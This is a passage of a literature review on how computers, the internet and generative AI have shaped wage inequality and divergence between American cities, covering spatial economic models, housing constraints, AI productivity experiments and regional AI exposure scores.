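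Wages also depended on how easily firms could hire. Among metropolitan counties, advanced internet use was associated with faster wage growth only where unemployment was below the median. The link was absent in the old industrial states around the Great Lakes. Where many people were looking for work, firms that adopted the internet may have been able to hire without raising pay.

These figures are average wages for everyone who worked in a county, before any adjustment for rent. If programmers in San Mateo got large raises and cleaners got none, the average would still rise. Forman and colleagues had no data to distinguish this from a general rise in skilled workers' pay, or to show how much of the gain went to landowners. Their study is therefore better evidence that the internet did not help poorer counties catch up than that most people in rich counties benefited.

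### The college premium in dense places since 2006

Between 2006 and 2018 the college premium rose by about 4 percentage points more in the most densely populated fifth of American areas than in the least dense fifth. *The Impact of Within-Occupation Technological Change on Spatial Sorting and Wage Inequality* (Roncone, 2025) attributes part of this difference to changes in the work done within occupations.

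Analysts at O*NET, a successor to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, rate how much each occupation requires each of 52 abilities. Roncone used these ratings to measure how far 430 occupations shifted between about 2008 and 2017 towards reasoning and problem-solving and away from manual, physical and other abilities. Roncone then scored each of 741 commuting zones based on the shifts in the occupations its workers held at the start of the period. This method relies on the assumption that an occupation changes in the same way everywhere, so the scores are estimates of how local work should have changed rather than direct measurements.

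The scores were higher where local industries were more exposed to new patents. This link was stronger in denser places and close to zero outside metropolitan areas when Roncone used earlier breakthrough patents as an instrument. These results make it more plausible that the scores reflect technology, though not necessarily computers. Nearly every broad group of occupations shifted towards reasoning, except office and sales jobs, where one might have expected computers to change the work most.

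In a zone whose score was higher by a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest scores, employment of college graduates grew by 2.8 per cent more over a decade, while their pay hardly differed. The pay of people with no more than a high-school education fell by 0.4 per cent relative to other zones, which widened the premium. Roncone suggests that graduates moved to places where demand for them rose, which kept their pay in line with other places, while less educated workers were less mobile.

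About 80 per cent of the relative loss for less educated workers came from lower pay within detailed occupations. Autor, by contrast, emphasizes that non-graduates in cities moved from middle-paid jobs to low-paid ones. The two explanations are compatible, especially as Autor's comparison goes back to 1980, but a clerk who falls behind on pay in the same job has a different experience from one who becomes a cleaner.

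The highest-scoring zones had already grown faster in the 1990s. A score higher by a tenth of the range was associated with population growth about half a standard deviation higher in that decade. When Roncone controlled for this earlier growth, the effects on jobs and wages shrank but remained significant. These data cannot show whether growing cities attract new technology or technology makes cities grow.

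### The same cities each time

These studies sort places by graduates, abstract work, internet use or population density, but the same places often rank high on several of these measures. The San Francisco Bay Area, for example, ranked near the top for PCs per worker, and two of its counties were among the leaders in both internet use and wage growth. The studies are so closely related that they are not independent tests of one idea. Anything else that favoured large, educated cities after 1980, such as the growth of finance, could look like an effect of technology in all of these studies.

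The timing limits the other possible explanations. The return to education began to rise faster in educated cities only after 1980, and the wage gains associated with the internet began in 1996. Another explanation would have to fit both dates, unless the two changes had different causes.

Unmeasured ability is another problem, because able people may have moved to the cities that adopted new technology. Beaudry and colleagues adjusted for selective migration using people's places of birth, and their estimates barely changed. Forman and colleagues could control for changes in a county's population and education, but they could not follow individual workers because their wage data are county averages.

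These comparisons also have the missing intercept problem. In the example with two technologies, a city with 64 graduates per 100 other workers and one with 81 would both switch entirely to PCs. Graduates' relative pay would rise by 40 per cent in each, so a study comparing the two would find no effect. As PCs became cheaper, more cities would pass the upper threshold, and comparisons between them would show less and less of PCs' effect on pay.

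## Spatial models: how much of the divergence technology explains

Several economists have tried to calculate how all cities would have fared if computers had stayed expensive, which comparisons between cities cannot show. They use calibrated spatial models, in which workers, firms and rents all respond to one another. Typically, they reset the price of computing to its old level and solve again for every city's wages, rents and jobs.

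The researchers must first specify how easily a firm can replace a person with a computer and how readily people move, and they often borrow these numbers from other studies. Anything they leave out of the model, such as Chinese imports, has no effect in the rerun. A close match to the data is weak evidence that a model has the right cause, because researchers can usually adjust a model with many parameters until it matches.

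### Expensive clerks and cheap computers

In *IT and Urban Polarization*, Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro (2021) start from the observation that information technology (IT), here computers and software, costs much the same everywhere, while a clerk in an expensive city has to earn enough to pay the local rent. An employer there therefore saves more by replacing the clerk with IT. If people spend a third of their income on housing, they need about 26 per cent more pay to be as well off in an otherwise equally attractive city where housing costs twice as much.

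The model describes the work that an occupation does in a city as

Output = (m^γ + A × k^γ)^(1/γ)

where m is labour, k is IT and A is the productivity of IT, which is the same in every city. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1 − γ), and γ differs between occupations. A revised version appeared in the American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics in January 2026. According to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), its estimated elasticity is 2.5 for routine mental jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, and 0.87 for nonroutine mental jobs, such as science and engineering. When IT becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to pay, employers therefore use 2.5 per cent more IT per clerk, but only 0.87 per cent more per engineer.

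Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour in one city and $25 in another. This 25 per cent gap is close to the actual pay gap of 27 per cent between the cheapest and most expensive groups of cities in 2015. Firms in the cheaper city at first spend $5 on IT for every $100 they pay their clerks. IT then becomes 65 per cent cheaper, as it did between 1990 and 2015.

| | Cheap city | Expensive city |
|---|---|---|
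| Cost of a clerk per hour | $20 | $25 |
| IT spending per $100 of clerks' pay, before | $5 | $7 |
| IT spending per $100 of clerks' pay, after | $24 | $34 |
| Clerks needed for work that used to take 100 | 76 | 69 |

Firms in the expensive city replace 31 of every 100 clerks, and firms in the cheap city replace 24, although both pay the same for IT. With an elasticity of 0.87, firms in either city replace only about 4 of every 100 engineers. Engineering work also becomes cheaper, so firms may want more of it and end up hiring more engineers. This example holds pay and the amount of work fixed, but the full model lets both change.

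In the published version, the fall in IT prices explains about 30 per cent of the relative decline of routine mental jobs in expensive cities. In the 2021 version, office and sales jobs fell as a share of employment by 2.5 percentage points more in the most expensive group of cities than in the cheapest group between 1990 and 2015. Cheaper IT accounts for 0.7 of those points, or 28 per cent. By the measure in the *Online Appendix for "IT and Urban Polarization"*, routine mental jobs were 8 per cent less common in the average cheap city than in the country as a whole in 1990, and 2 per cent more common in 2015.

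The researchers also compared IT budgets across 217 metropolitan areas in 2015. A city whose local price index had been 21 per cent higher than another's in 1980 spent 3.7 per cent more on IT per worker, or about $107. Within the same company, sites in expensive cities also spent more, though by only 2.2 per cent. With local prices in the equation, neither the 1980 share of graduates nor the 1980 share of routine mental jobs predicted IT budgets. This challenges Beaudry and colleagues, who emphasize graduates, and Autor and Dorn, who emphasize routine work. But a total IT budget in 2015 is a different measure from the number of PCs in the 1990s. The share of graduates also still helped to predict where routine mental jobs declined, about as well as local prices did.

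The model does worse on other outcomes. It predicts that cheaper IT should have raised the share of nonroutine mental jobs by 1.1 percentage points more in expensive cities than in cheap ones, but the actual difference was 0.1. It also predicts a rise in average pay in manual jobs, which fell. The gap in average pay between expensive and cheap cities hardly changed in these data after 1990, and in the model IT increases it by only about 1 per cent. The 30 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much IT contributed to the faster loss of office jobs in some cities, and it does not explain why those cities pay more.

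Differences between cities are also a small part of American wage inequality. Eeckhout and colleagues find that about 95 per cent of the variance in hourly wages was within cities in both 1980 and 2015. The variance between cities doubled over those years, from 0.011 to 0.023, but the variance within them grew much more in absolute terms, from 0.227 to 0.385.

In the 2021 version, the researchers chose the elasticities so that the national mix of jobs would respond to IT prices as it does in an earlier model of the whole American economy. They did not estimate the elasticities by comparing cities in either version. They also used a figure from other studies for how readily people move, which implies that a 1 per cent rise in a city's pay after housing costs attracts about 4 per cent more residents. The 2021 elasticities were 3.2 for routine jobs and 0.59 for nonroutine mental ones. The revision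 brought them considerably closer together, yet the share explained barely changed. This gives some support to the 30 per cent estimate, but not to any assumptions that both versions share. Hedtrich expects AI, too, to have particularly strong effects in expensive cities if the mechanism is right.

### Technology that suits large firms

In *The Geography of Business Dynamism and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, a working paper last revised in September 2025, Rubinton (2020) models a new technology that has a high fixed cost, lowers the cost of each further unit and makes more use of skilled workers. For example, if a company-wide software system costs $1 million a year and saves $2 on each sale, a firm with 800,000 sales a year gains $600,000, and one with 300,000 loses $400,000.

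Firms sell more in large cities, so more of them adopt the technology there. Adoption is also higher in cities whose firms already used skilled workers productively, and in cities with amenities that skilled workers like, since those workers accept lower relative pay there. The adopters then push up local wages and rents, and some small firms that still use the old technology close. Those firms relied more on less skilled workers, so demand shifts further towards skilled ones. Rubinton attributes 46 per cent of the growing productivity gap between big and small cities, and 29 per cent of the growing gap in relative demand for skilled workers, to these closures.

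Rubinton matches the model to the cities of 1980 and then introduces the technology. The model reproduces all of the later change in how the skill premium and the share of skilled workers rise with city size, and just over half of the change in how business turnover varies with city size. Firms opened and closed at similar rates in big and small cities in 1980, but faster in big ones by 2018. These results make it plausible that a technology with a high fixed cost caused the divergence. They are weaker evidence that computers did, because Rubinton introduces the technology as a single event and does not use recorded computer prices.

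Firms' spending fits the model in most respects. Between 2003 and 2013, spending on information and communication technology was higher in cities that had been large and well educated in 1980, and in cities where the skill premium had been high. The skill premium result is hard to reconcile with Beaudry and colleagues, who found more PCs where graduates had been cheap to hire.

Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2025), in *Urban-Biased Growth*, also give firm size the central role, but they use the recorded fall in IT prices. They estimate that this fall accounts for about 75 per cent of the increase in how steeply wages rise with population density. In 1980, average pay in the densest tenth of the country, which consists of New York and Chicago, was 32 per cent higher than in the least dense tenth. By 2015 it was 71 per cent higher.

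Almost all of this increase came from business services, a sector that includes finance, information and professional firms. Pay in this sector was 40 per cent higher in the densest places than in the least dense in 1980 and 117 per cent higher in 2015, while the gap in other sectors changed little. Workplaces with more than 100 employees account for over two-thirds of the sector's contribution. An earlier version of the paper, *Skilled Scalable Services* (2020), identified four industries that already employed many graduates and used IT heavily in 1980: information, finance and insurance, professional services, and the management of companies.

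In the model, the effect on local wages depends on how much firms spend on IT relative to labour. Suppose IT makes up 20 per cent of a big-city bank's costs and labour the other 80. A 10 per cent fall in the price of IT cuts the bank's total costs by 2 per cent, so it can raise wages by 2.5 per cent before its costs return to their original level. If IT makes up only 5 per cent of a small-town firm's costs and labour 95, the same price fall lets the firm raise wages by about 0.5 per cent. Competition for workers leads firms to pass these savings on as higher pay.

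Large firms use more IT per worker, and business-service firms are larger in dense cities, so the fall in IT prices raises wages most there. In the May 2024 version, Eckert and colleagues removed the link between a firm's size and its IT use and reran the model. The fall in prices then produced virtually no extra wage growth in dense cities, so the 75 per cent depends on large firms using more IT because they are large. The researchers estimate this relationship from firms' recorded investments, but large firms also differ from small ones in what they produce and whom they employ.

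This model and the one by Eeckhout and colleagues differ on how high wages affect IT spending. When IT readily replaces workers, high wages lead firms in expensive cities to buy more of it. When IT and labour are complements, as Eckert and colleagues assume, high wages reduce the share of costs that goes to IT, so dense cities benefit less from cheap computing. The effect of firm size has to outweigh this for dense cities to gain more than other places. Each assumption may be right for some jobs, since Eeckhout and colleagues find that IT replaces clerks but complements engineers.

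The results for business services also make it harder to argue that technology helped graduates in general. Wages grew faster in dense places for workers with and without degrees, but only within that sector. Doctors' pay, for example, grew at about the same rate everywhere. Only 28 per cent of graduates worked in business services in 2015. Big cities may have pulled ahead in pay mainly because of their business services firms, and graduates in other local sectors shared little of the gain.

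### Skilled workers who make each other more productive

Giannone's model combines skill-biased technology with agglomeration. After 1980, new technology raises demand for graduates across the country. Graduates are more productive in cities that already have many of them, so they move there and make those cities more productive still. Before 1980, technology did not favour skilled workers, and poorer cities caught up as it spread.

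The strength of this feedback is estimated from differences between cities in housing regulation, available land and routine work. The estimated spillover from a city's concentration of skilled workers to their own productivity is 0.62 (standard error 0.23). For less skilled workers it is −0.19 (standard error 0.12), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This difference allows pay to stop converging between cities for graduates while it continues to converge for other workers.

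It is less clear how much of the change Giannone attributes to technology alone. The 2017 abstract attributes about 80 per cent of the decline in convergence among highly skilled workers to skill-biased technology, while the 2018 slides attribute 80 per cent of the decline to technology and agglomeration together. A CV hosted by CREI (2026), a research centre in Barcelona, lists the study as a working paper under revision for the Journal of Political Economy, so the figure may change.

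Technology and agglomeration are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. Giannone removes agglomeration from the model first, then technology, then housing and finally migration costs. The order can change how much of the gap is attributed to each. Suppose technology alone would widen a pay gap by 2 log points, agglomeration alone by 1, and the two together by 5. Removing agglomeration first cuts the gap from 5 to 2, so agglomeration accounts for 3 points and technology for 2. In the reverse order, technology accounts for 4 and agglomeration for 1. Reporting a single figure for the two together avoids this problem, because their combined contribution is 5 points in either order.

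Baum-Snow, Freedman and Pavan (2014), in *Why Has Urban Inequality Increased?*, put even more weight on the gains from city size. In 1980, the ratio of college to high-school pay was about 1.3 per cent higher in a city twice the size of another. By 2005–2007, the difference was 3.6 per cent. Using data on manufacturing, they asked how much of this increase came from investment in capital, the supply of skilled workers, and changes in who benefits from being in a large city. They used immigration as a source of changes in the supply of skilled labour that did not simply follow local demand.

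They found that large cities had become more productive places for skilled workers, and that this directly accounts for 79 to 91 per cent of the faster growth of inequality there. In their estimates, capital complements skilled workers, but it contributes little on net to the difference between large and small cities, because the gains from city size shifted away from capital and towards skill.

This model is less complete than the others because it takes the size of each city as given. Its skill bias is also a residual, the part of the change that capital and labour supply do not explain, and the researchers leave its causes to future work. Computers could be responsible if they made it more useful for skilled people to work near each other, but so could anything else that raised skilled workers' productivity in large cities. The focus on manufacturing is another limit, because Eckert and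 colleagues find that manufacturing slightly offset the faster wage growth in dense places.

### Why the shares do not add up

| Study | Why some cities gain more | Change to explain | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeckhout and colleagues | Clerks cost more where housing does | Faster decline of routine mental jobs in expensive cities, 1990–2015 | About 30% |
| Giannone | Graduates are more productive near other graduates | Decline in wage convergence, 1980–2010 | About 80%, with agglomeration |
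| Rubinton | Firms with more sales can afford a high fixed cost | Steeper rise of the skill premium and skill share with city size since 1980 | All |
| Eckert and colleagues | Large business-service firms use more IT | Steeper rise of wages with density, 1980–2015 | About 75% |
| Baum-Snow and colleagues | City size became more valuable to skilled workers | Faster growth of the skill premium in larger cities, 1980–2007 | 79–91%, as a residual |

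These percentages sum to well over 100, but adding them is meaningless because each is a share of something different. Even changes that sound alike can be distinct. Eckert and colleagues find that after 1980 wages grew faster in denser places, but at about the same rate in places with low and high initial wages. A model could therefore explain why dense places pulled ahead without explaining why wages stopped converging.

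The explanations also overlap. If a bank in New York installs an accounting system, Eeckhout and colleagues would relate the purchase to the cost of clerks there, Rubinton to the bank's sales, and Eckert and colleagues to its size. Adding the three effects would count the same system three times.

The share of the divergence that a model attributes to technology can also depend on a parameter that has little to do with computers. *Spatial Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2019), a preliminary study, models well-paid workers who respond to higher wages by doing less housework and buying more services, such as cleaning and childcare. In its calibration, skill-biased technology advances faster in large cities. If it instead advances equally everywhere, the difference between large and small cities in the growth of high-skilled jobs shrinks by 81 per cent, and the difference for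 low-skilled jobs by 10 per cent. If households replace housework with bought services twice as readily, the figure for low-skilled jobs rises to 23 per cent, while the figure for high-skilled jobs hardly changes.

All of these studies give a large role to technology or the gains from city size, but they contradict each other on the mechanism. Baum-Snow and colleagues find only a small net role for capital, while cheap IT capital accounts for the whole result in the model by Eckert and colleagues. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that trade and robots also changed local employment, but their model includes neither. The evidence that technology contributed substantially to the divergence is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

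### Did housing stop the convergence?

Ganong and Shoag (2016), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, explain the end of convergence by limits on housing construction, without relying on new technology. For a century before 1980, incomes in American states converged at 1.8 per cent a year, and people moved from poor states to rich ones. The newcomers held down wages in the rich states, which helped the poor ones catch up. Once rich places limited construction, more demand for homes led to higher prices instead of more homes, and less-skilled workers stopped coming.

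Ganong and Shoag illustrate this with lawyers and janitors in the New York area and the Deep South. Both occupations earn considerably more in New York, but housing there costs 21 per cent of a lawyer's income and 52 per cent of a janitor's. Suppose pay is 40 per cent higher in New York for both. A janitor who earns $20,000 in the South and spends $6,000 on housing has $14,000 left. In New York the same janitor earns $28,000 and has $13,440 left. A lawyer who earns $100,000 in the South and spends $15,000 on housing has $85,000 left there and $110,600 in New York, so only the lawyer gains by moving. In the actual data, too, janitors now have less left after housing in the New York area than in the Deep South, although they once had more.

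No record of land-use rules covered the whole country over time, so the researchers built one by counting state appeals court decisions that mention "land use". In states with tight rules, high incomes led to less new building than before and to higher house prices. Skilled workers moved in and unskilled workers moved out. Incomes continued to converge among places without tight limits.

They then tested whether regulation was the cause. The total number of court cases in a state did not predict the same changes, so the result does not simply reflect busy courts. Convergence slowed after 1985 among states that already had many land-use cases in 1965, but not among the others. It also slowed most among places where geography limits building. These tests make it likely that housing limits slowed convergence. They do not rule out technology, because places such as New York and San Francisco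 are short of land and also have many of the firms that gained most from computers.

Ganong and Shoag call their explanation complementary to the ones based on technology, and in several of the models it is. In the model by Eeckhout and colleagues, firms in expensive cities replace more clerks because housing costs are high. Supplying 1 per cent more housing raises its price by about 0.5 per cent in the cheapest cities and 1.2 per cent in the most expensive, so a rise in demand for workers pushes up rents and labour costs more where they are already high. Between 1990 and 2015, employment in the most expensive cities fell by about 29 per cent relative to the cheapest. In the model, the fall in IT prices explains almost none of this, and Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that easier building in cheap cities may be part of the reason.

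Building more homes would not necessarily narrow the gap between small and large cities, however. In Rubinton's model, subsidizing construction in big cities makes rents much more equal across the country, and workers move to the big cities. Janitors could again afford to move to New York. Average wages rise and more firms use the new technology, but small cities lose population.

The two explanations differ on what would have happened without computers. If tighter housing rules ended convergence, it would have slowed even without them. If Giannone is right that technology and agglomeration account for 80 per cent of the decline in convergence, everything else, including housing and migration costs, can account for only a fifth. Ganong and Shoag give no comparable share, but they estimate that national hourly wage inequality would have risen about 10 per cent less from 1980 to 2010 if convergence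 had continued at its earlier pace.

Wages by education are the best evidence for separating the effects of housing shortages from those of rising demand for graduates. If high rents had kept less skilled workers out of rich cities, those who stayed should have faced less competition, and their pay should have remained well above that of similar workers elsewhere. But after 1980, wages kept converging between places for workers without degrees and stopped converging for graduates, who continued to move to rich cities. Rising demand for graduates explains this more easily than a housing shortage does. Housing can still widen the gap in average income between places by changing who lives where.

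Eckert and colleagues also find that wages grew faster in dense places in Europe, which American land-use rules alone cannot explain. But many European cities also restrict building, so the comparison does not rule out housing as a cause.

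## Which workers and places AI should affect: experiments and exposure scores

In most accounts of the years after 1980, computers replaced clerks and helped engineers. Generative AI, which learns from examples to produce text, code and images, can do parts of both jobs. It is therefore hard to fit into the 2003 task model, in which a computer can take over a task only once someone has written down the rules.

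*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares systems that learn with earlier software for medical diagnosis. A program built to estimate how ten variables relate to a disease could not discover that an eleventh also mattered. A modern system can find the eleventh in the data, along with patterns that no doctor has put into words. Autor and Thompson conclude that AI has arguably overcome the limit Polanyi described, that people know more than they can tell.

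In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Two experiments from 2026 tested AI on similar work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) asked adults in Argentina to read several sources about a business problem, work out its cause and write to their boss with a solution. People who relied heavily on an AI assistant did well even when they put little time and effort into the task. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes an experiment on preparing for a negotiation. Without AI, experienced negotiators prepared better than novices, but with it, people who had never negotiated did about as well. The assistant in the Argentine experiment ran on GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

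### What is left of the 2003 model

The 2003 model's claim that nonroutine mental work is safe from machines no longer holds. But its equations can still apply if L_R stands for work that machines do cheaply and L_N for all other work. This redefinition changes which people do each kind of work. Graduates gained from computers because they had a comparative advantage in tasks that computers could not do, and AI can now do many of those tasks.

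Comparative advantage still applies even if AI is better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of AI computing can draft 20 contracts or settle 2 disputes, while a lawyer can draft 1 contract or settle 1 dispute in an hour. Using AI to settle a dispute means drafting 10 fewer contracts, while having the lawyer settle it means drafting only 1 fewer. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the disputes to the lawyer.

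But comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay. If anyone can buy unlimited AI computing for $40 an hour, and the AI settles a dispute in half an hour, clients who are happy with its work will pay the lawyer no more than $20 per dispute. If the price of computing falls to $4 an hour, the most the lawyer can charge falls to $2. In the 2003 model, the price of computing capped the wage for routine work in the same way.

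It may also still be true, as in the model, that a task becomes more valuable when machines make the work that goes with it cheaper. A lawsuit requires written filings and an appearance in court. If AI makes the filings almost free but only a person may appear in court, lawsuits become cheaper, more people bring them, and lawyers can charge more for their time in court. This lasts only while some necessary part of the work still needs a person. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer beat either one alone for a short time, until computers improved so much that the human no longer helped. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

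### The expert and inexpert parts of a job

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson 2025) argues that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the harder or the easier parts of a job. The main example is two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Pay here means hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
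| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with harder work, such as finding out why two records disagree. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left mainly counting and stocking. Many more people could then do the job, and their competition held down pay.

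The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The second is that each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so an employer cannot give the hard ones to a specialist and the easy ones to a lower-paid worker. This second assumption is more doubtful, since employers do sometimes split jobs up.

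Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that had disappeared or been added. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, counting rare words that belong to a particular field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs of expertise. When an occupation's average expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent, and its employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. Simply gaining tasks tended to raise both pay and employment.

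This helps explain why routine occupations lost jobs after 1980 without consistently losing pay. It does not prove the mechanism, because a task can disappear from a job description for reasons other than automation. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have been lost because clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

The same AI tool can affect two people in one occupation differently. For a senior software engineer, writing standard code is a chore, and handing it to AI leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing that code is the most expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, although more people may enter the field. Thompson gave MIT Sloan an older example from taxi driving. When satellite navigation arrived, drivers' knowledge of local streets lost its value,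 and their wages fell, but the number of drivers grew.

According to Quartz, Autor argued in 2024 that AI could help people without degrees make higher-stakes decisions and so restore some of the middle-paid work that computers and trade had destroyed. For example, a nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic tool could do part of a doctor's job. If the law allows this, the nurse practitioner's pay might rise and the doctor's might fall.

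### Who gains from an AI assistant

In an early experiment summarized by Cruces and colleagues, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished much faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained the most.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found the same pattern in a real workplace. A company introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The number of issues an agent resolved per hour rose by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent or more among novices and less skilled agents. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents seem to have learned the habits of good agents from the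 assistant. Some of this learning lasted. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before using it (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026).

The best customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did worse with AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 in which the company gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 new agents. Those with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the estimated effect of using it on ratings is larger, at 0.18 points. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

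The weaker agents gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. When these agents used AI, they spent more time away in other chats, which may have disrupted a routine that already worked. Everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, so it provides little evidence about agents with long experience.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps less experienced or more experienced software developers more. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined randomized trials of an AI coding assistant at three large companies, with 4,867 developers. Those with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more. But Cruces and colleagues also cite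 a 2026 study by Daniotti and others, based on data from more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers in a trial with small businesses in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 entrepreneurs with businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops, according to Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*. Some received a business assistant based on GPT-4. The latest abstract reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different advice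 to follow.

That difference may explain why the results conflict. A support agent can usually send the AI's answer unchanged, so a novice with AI performs almost like an expert. A shopkeeper who gets ten suggestions has to know which one suits the shop. Judgement also matters when the AI is wrong. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that on tasks GPT-4 could handle, the weaker half improved by about 43 per cent and the stronger half by 17 per cent. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 per cent less likely to solve it correctly. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so this harm should shrink on any given task.

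The skill that matters may also be a new one, the ability to get useful answers from AI and check them. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without AI. This ability predicted how much AI helped them, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at it gained little or even did worse. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals analysing data with an AI agent, expertise mattered more to whether the result was valid and the person could defend it than to whether it looked finished. A trial that scores only how complete the work looks could therefore overstate how far AI closes the gap between more and less expert workers.

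Most of these trials compare people within one occupation, who often have similar schooling. Cruces and colleagues instead compared people with different levels of education. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 and gave a random half access to AI. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree. Without AI, they scored 0.55 standard deviations below the more educated group. AI raised both groups' scores and narrowed the gap to 0.14.

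All participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who had not, so they had not simply relied on AI to do the work. But they scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated people who had also used it. The experiment took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about jobs that take years to learn.

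### From one task to pay

Someone who becomes more productive does not necessarily earn more. If AI lets many more people write a good report, the price of reports may fall, and even people who now write better reports may earn less. Employers may also have junior staff write the reports and move their best people to work that AI cannot do, where the gap between strong and weak workers may be wider. A trial normally misses such changes because it gives AI to a few people while wages and the number of jobs stay the same. This is another form of the missing intercept problem. Cruces and colleagues accept that the effect on the labour market also depends on how employers reorganize work and on who gets and uses AI.

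Pay gaps between cities can widen even if pay becomes more equal within an occupation. Suppose analysts make up 40% of workers in a city and 10% in a town. In both places, half the analysts are weaker and half stronger, and everyone else earns $15 an hour.

| | Weaker analysts | Stronger analysts | City average | Town average | Gap between places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | $30 | $19.00 | $16.00 | $3.00 |
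| If AI raises analysts' average pay | $26 | $32 | $20.60 | $16.40 | $4.20 |
| If AI lowers it | $22 | $22 | $17.80 | $15.70 | $2.10 |

Analysts' pay becomes more equal in both cases. But because more analysts live in the city, the gap between the city and the town grows if analysts as a group gain and shrinks if they lose.

### How to score a place

An exposure score estimates how much of the work in a place AI could do or help with. Researchers first rate tasks or skills, then average the ratings for each occupation or industry, and finally weight those averages by the local mix of jobs. For example, a city and a town might have these shares of four kinds of work:

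| Work | Exposure score | Share of city jobs | Share of town jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.50 | 40% | 20% |
| Clerical | 0.60 | 25% | 15% |
| Service | 0.15 | 15% | 25% |
| Manual | 0.10 | 20% | 40% |

The city's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.39. The same calculation for the town gives 0.27.

In August 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published scores of this kind for 386 American metropolitan areas. The scores build on its *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025), which rated almost 2,900 skills by how far generative AI could take them over. A metropolitan area's score is the percentage of skills in a typical local job advertisement that AI could largely handle, with or without a person checking. San Jose scored highest, at 59, followed by Seattle at 57 and Washington at 54. Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and Homosassa Springs,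 Florida, scored lowest, at about 40. Only ten areas scored about 49 or more, so the other 376 were within roughly nine points of each other.

*The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, combines data on the jobs people hold, rather than job advertisements, with ratings of occupations by researchers at OpenAI. It estimates that AI could change at least half the tasks of 43 per cent of workers in San Jose and 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The average is 35 per cent in metropolitan areas and 30 per cent elsewhere. The OECD (2024), an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates a wider gap between town and country, with 32 per cent of urban workers and 21 per cent of rural ones in exposed jobs. Its regional figures range from 45 per cent in places such as Stockholm and Prague to 13 per cent in Cauca, Colombia.

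All three sources contrast this pattern with that of earlier automation or find that the most exposed places are centres of office and technical work. Brookings makes the strongest claim, calling the new geography the exact opposite of the old one. That is too strong if the old geography includes office computers, because Autor and Dorn's routine employment share was high in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles as well as in factory towns.

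The map also depends on the ratings. *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) used scores by the economist Michael Webb, who measured how closely the text of AI patents matched job descriptions. The map in Brookings' *How AI will affect American cities* then showed high exposure in Detroit; Louisville, Kentucky; and Bakersfield, a farming and logistics centre in California. Those places appear relatively less exposed in later maps mainly because researchers were rating a different kind of AI.

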